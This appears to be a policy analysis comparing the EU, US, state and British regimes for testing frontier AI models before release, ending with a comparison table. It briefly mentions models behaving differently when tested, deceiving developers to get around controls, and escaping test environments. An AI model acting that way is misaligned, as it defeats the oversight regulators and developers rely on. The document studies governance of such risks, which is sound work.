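The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Power is somewhat less concentrated than this criticism suggests, because under the order the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency share the work of building the benchmark. But all three are part of the same government, and one person makes the final determination.

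The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, assess the models before officials make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and expert staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. However, they depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The plan therefore protects better against pressure from developers than against a mistake that the NSA does not want to admit.

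In a separate accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. If an auditor raises an alarm about M in January, the company will decide how much weight to give it.

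### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act goes further than any American law in force. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also add a model partly because of its test results, so worrying results may bring a smaller model under the rules. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

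The details are in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories agree to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, to test each model for dangers including hacking and loss of control, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. If M's result puts its risk above the accepted level, the developer must add safeguards, restrict M or hold it back.

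This is a condition for release, and the developer decides whether M meets it. The developer has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on M by the time it puts M on the market, but it does not need the office's approval.

Afterwards, the Commission can demand documents, test M itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and also to restrict, withdraw or recall M. A developer that refuses the request, or does not give the Commission access for its tests, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion, so withholding evidence is much more expensive in the EU than in California.

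Under the code, a signatory normally needs outside evaluators to test its model in addition to its own testing. If it has searched early and found nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code does not specify how much to allow, so a developer in a hurry could allow very little.

Of the regimes in force, the EU's comes closest to giving test results the weight that the science supports. A pass does not bind the Commission, while a worrying result can lead to anything from a new safeguard to a recall. The regime is weakest on misalignment, where even a good result is weak evidence of how a capable model will behave in new situations. A developer could still rely on such a result to judge the risk of loss of control acceptable. The AI Office should therefore ask what would justify releasing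 the model without that result, and it should ask early, because a recall does little good once people have downloaded copies of the model.

### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain's AISI is one of the strongest government testing teams, but it has relied on developers agreeing to have their models tested. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill.

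In 2025, ministers held that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. They argued mainly that AI has many applications, and that the regulators of medicine or finance understand the risks in their own fields better than a single AI regulator would. This approach is reasonable for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but less suited to M's attack on an electricity company, because the criminals who use M will not consult a regulator.

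Under voluntary testing, companies may share more with AISI because it cannot punish them, and AISI can replace a test as soon as models outgrow it. But its results have no legal force over developers. A worrying result can lead the government to warn electricity companies, as it did after the tests on Zero Energy, while the developer can still release the model. Developers can also refuse access without breaking a testing law, so AISI may have the least evidence about the companies that most need checking.

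### Three proposals in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since produced a revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

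In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, private bodies called independent verification organisations would assess whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, and a third-party auditor would certify that the developer followed it. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, explains that the department would otherwise intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* adds that emergency orders could suspend or restrict a model even inside the company that built it.

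This design uses a test result to trigger government powers, and its effect depends mostly on how sure officials must be before they act. Suppose they need to be 80% sure that M is dangerous. In the earlier invented example, where one model in ten was dangerous, an alarm from the better test left a 61% probability of danger, which is too low for an emergency order. A second alarm, from a test with the same error rates whose mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, would raise the probability to about 96%. A power reserved for imminent catastrophe may therefore be useless after a single alarm, unless officials can also order a short pause for a second test.

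The July bill also treats some alarming test results differently from incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside a designed evaluation. California's law has a similar exception. Without the exception, a developer that tested hard for deception would have to report any it provoked, which would encourage gentler tests. With the exception, a regulator might not learn of a serious result until the company published a summary. A separate duty to give regulators such results in confidence, with no penalty attached, would deal with both problems.

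Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. On paper it would be a large change, because Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any mandatory approval. Independent verification organisations would do the checking. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

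When a model needs approval, the developer bears the burden of missing evidence, because M stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied. But the standard of proof can also be too strict. If officials had to be 99% sure that M was safe, a pass on the better test would not be enough, since it leaves a 3.4% probability of danger. Even two passes on independent tests would leave 1.1%, still above the 1% limit. The regulator would have to refuse every such model, find other evidence, or quietly accept weaker proof than the law required.

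The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

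Putting government staff inside companies would solve some of the problems of outside testing. The evaluators would not depend on a developer for their income, and they might see enough of a model's training to judge whether the model was behaving differently in tests. But they would still have no reliable test for misalignment, so better access would not justify standards that treated a good result on today's tests as proof of safe behaviour.

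Another part of the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much a developer puts into building them. Limiting capability gains requires a scale that is consistent across models. AISI cannot yet say how much harder one of its simulated networks is than another, so nobody could enforce a limit on the growth of hacking ability very precisely. Inputs such as computing power would be easier to measure, but a limit on them would miss gains from better training methods.

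Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but think its timetable is its biggest problem. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Recently, developers have replaced their best models several times within 18 months. The government could use part of the delay to measure how many dangerous models its tests miss, but it would need some power to act on alarms in the meantime.

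### The argument over release gates

Supporters of gates say companies should not judge their own products. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from test environments and hack other companies. Maloy makes a more modest argument in the same release, saying that developers of the most powerful systems should be able to show they have "done their homework" before the systems are widely used.

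Consumer groups and AI safety organisations made a similar case to Senate leaders in a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations, arguing that voluntary transparency will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". Their argument has some support, since most of the serious findings reported by outside evaluators led to no visible response from the company concerned.

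One objection to a gate is that it needs tests that nobody has yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and gate on government purchases in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depend on methods that do not exist. The paper also points out that the evaluator could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if testing ran late, which would reward the developer for delaying the tests. A law could avoid this by extending the restriction whenever the developer caused the delay, and by giving the government a deadline when its own testers did.

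The lack of testing methods is a strong argument against a rule that a pass must lead to approval, but a weaker one against a rule that lets the government stop M after a verified attack. Carpenter and Ezell's history of drug regulation also suggests that requiring approval can help produce the testing methods it depends on.

Cost is another objection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that parts of the industry opposed the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. Supporters of the July bill answered that it would apply only to companies that spend heavily on AI research. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, says this would spare smaller innovators needless red tape. The limit would exempt companies that are generally less able to afford audits, but it could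 also exempt dangerous models if smaller companies learn to train capable ones cheaply.

A weak federal law could also be worse than none. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anyone judging a bill should therefore check whether it adds a power to act on worrying test results or limits the powers officials already have.

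The best argument for disclosure rules is that they do little harm if the tests turn out to be poor. But if a single release can cause a catastrophe, disclosure may come too late, which is the best argument for making release depend on test results. A reasonable law could require disclosure for every frontier model, impose a temporary block after a verified alarm about a catastrophic ability, and require full approval only where society can live for years with what happens by default if a model doesn't pass.

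### Changing the weights without a new law

The EU can adjust fastest among the regimes with binding duties. Its AI Act refers to the "state of the art" instead of naming specific tests, so developers' obligations change as methods improve. The AI Office can also encourage revisions to the Code of Practice, such as requiring developers to give outside evaluators deeper access before relying on a passing result.

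Under Executive Order 14409, the agencies can replace the benchmark or move the threshold at any time. Because the benchmark is classified, the public may never learn that the weight given to the result has changed. The agencies cannot make the result a condition of release, and a later president could revoke the order.

In California, developers can change how much weight a test gets by rewriting their frameworks, but the state has little power to change it. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, which would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

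The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, after public consultation. That official could require every framework to state what the company will do after a test raises an alarm and what evidence it needs beyond a passing result. The government-set standards in the SAFE draft could be changed in the same way. Officials can also use such powers to weaken a rule when companies press for it, so they should have to publish their reasons and the test's record whenever they change how much weight a test gets.

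The table gives the position in early December 2026, except for Britain, where it gives the policy that ministers set out in 2025.

| Regime | Tests and testers | What an alarm does | What a pass does | If evidence is missing | Fit with the science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Developers test for systemic risks, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own tests | Signatories must reduce an unacceptable risk or hold the model back; the Commission can restrict or recall it | Supports the developer's own decision to release; does not bind the Commission | Possible fines; signatories must allow for the uncertainty | Good for alarms; developers may rely too much on passes |
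| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers choose and describe their tests | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Informs the public | Possible fine, but the release stands | Right for passes, too weak for alarms |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Informs the public | Possible fine | As for California |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Developers' frameworks, with independent audits | Informs; the audit may expose broken promises | Informs the public | The audit may reveal the gap | Better checking, but alarms still too weak |
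| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Government agencies run a classified hacking benchmark | Leads to an offer of up to 30 days' government access | No further examination under the order | Nothing | Good use of alarms; low scores get too much trust |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Licensed private organisations check developers | Can trigger a block | Informs; no binding federal safety standards | In the July version, release does not wait for approval | Good if officials can order a pause after one alarm |
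| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent verification organisations | Can stop approval | Supports approval | No release without approval | Depends on the proof required; a pass alone should not be enough |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Can block internal use or release | Helps to show that a model meets government standards | The developer must still meet the standards | Strong on access and alarms; the standards may outrun the tests |
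| Britain (voluntary) | AISI, by agreement with developers | Informs the government and possible victims | Informs | Nothing | Good for learning, with no power over a developer that refuses |
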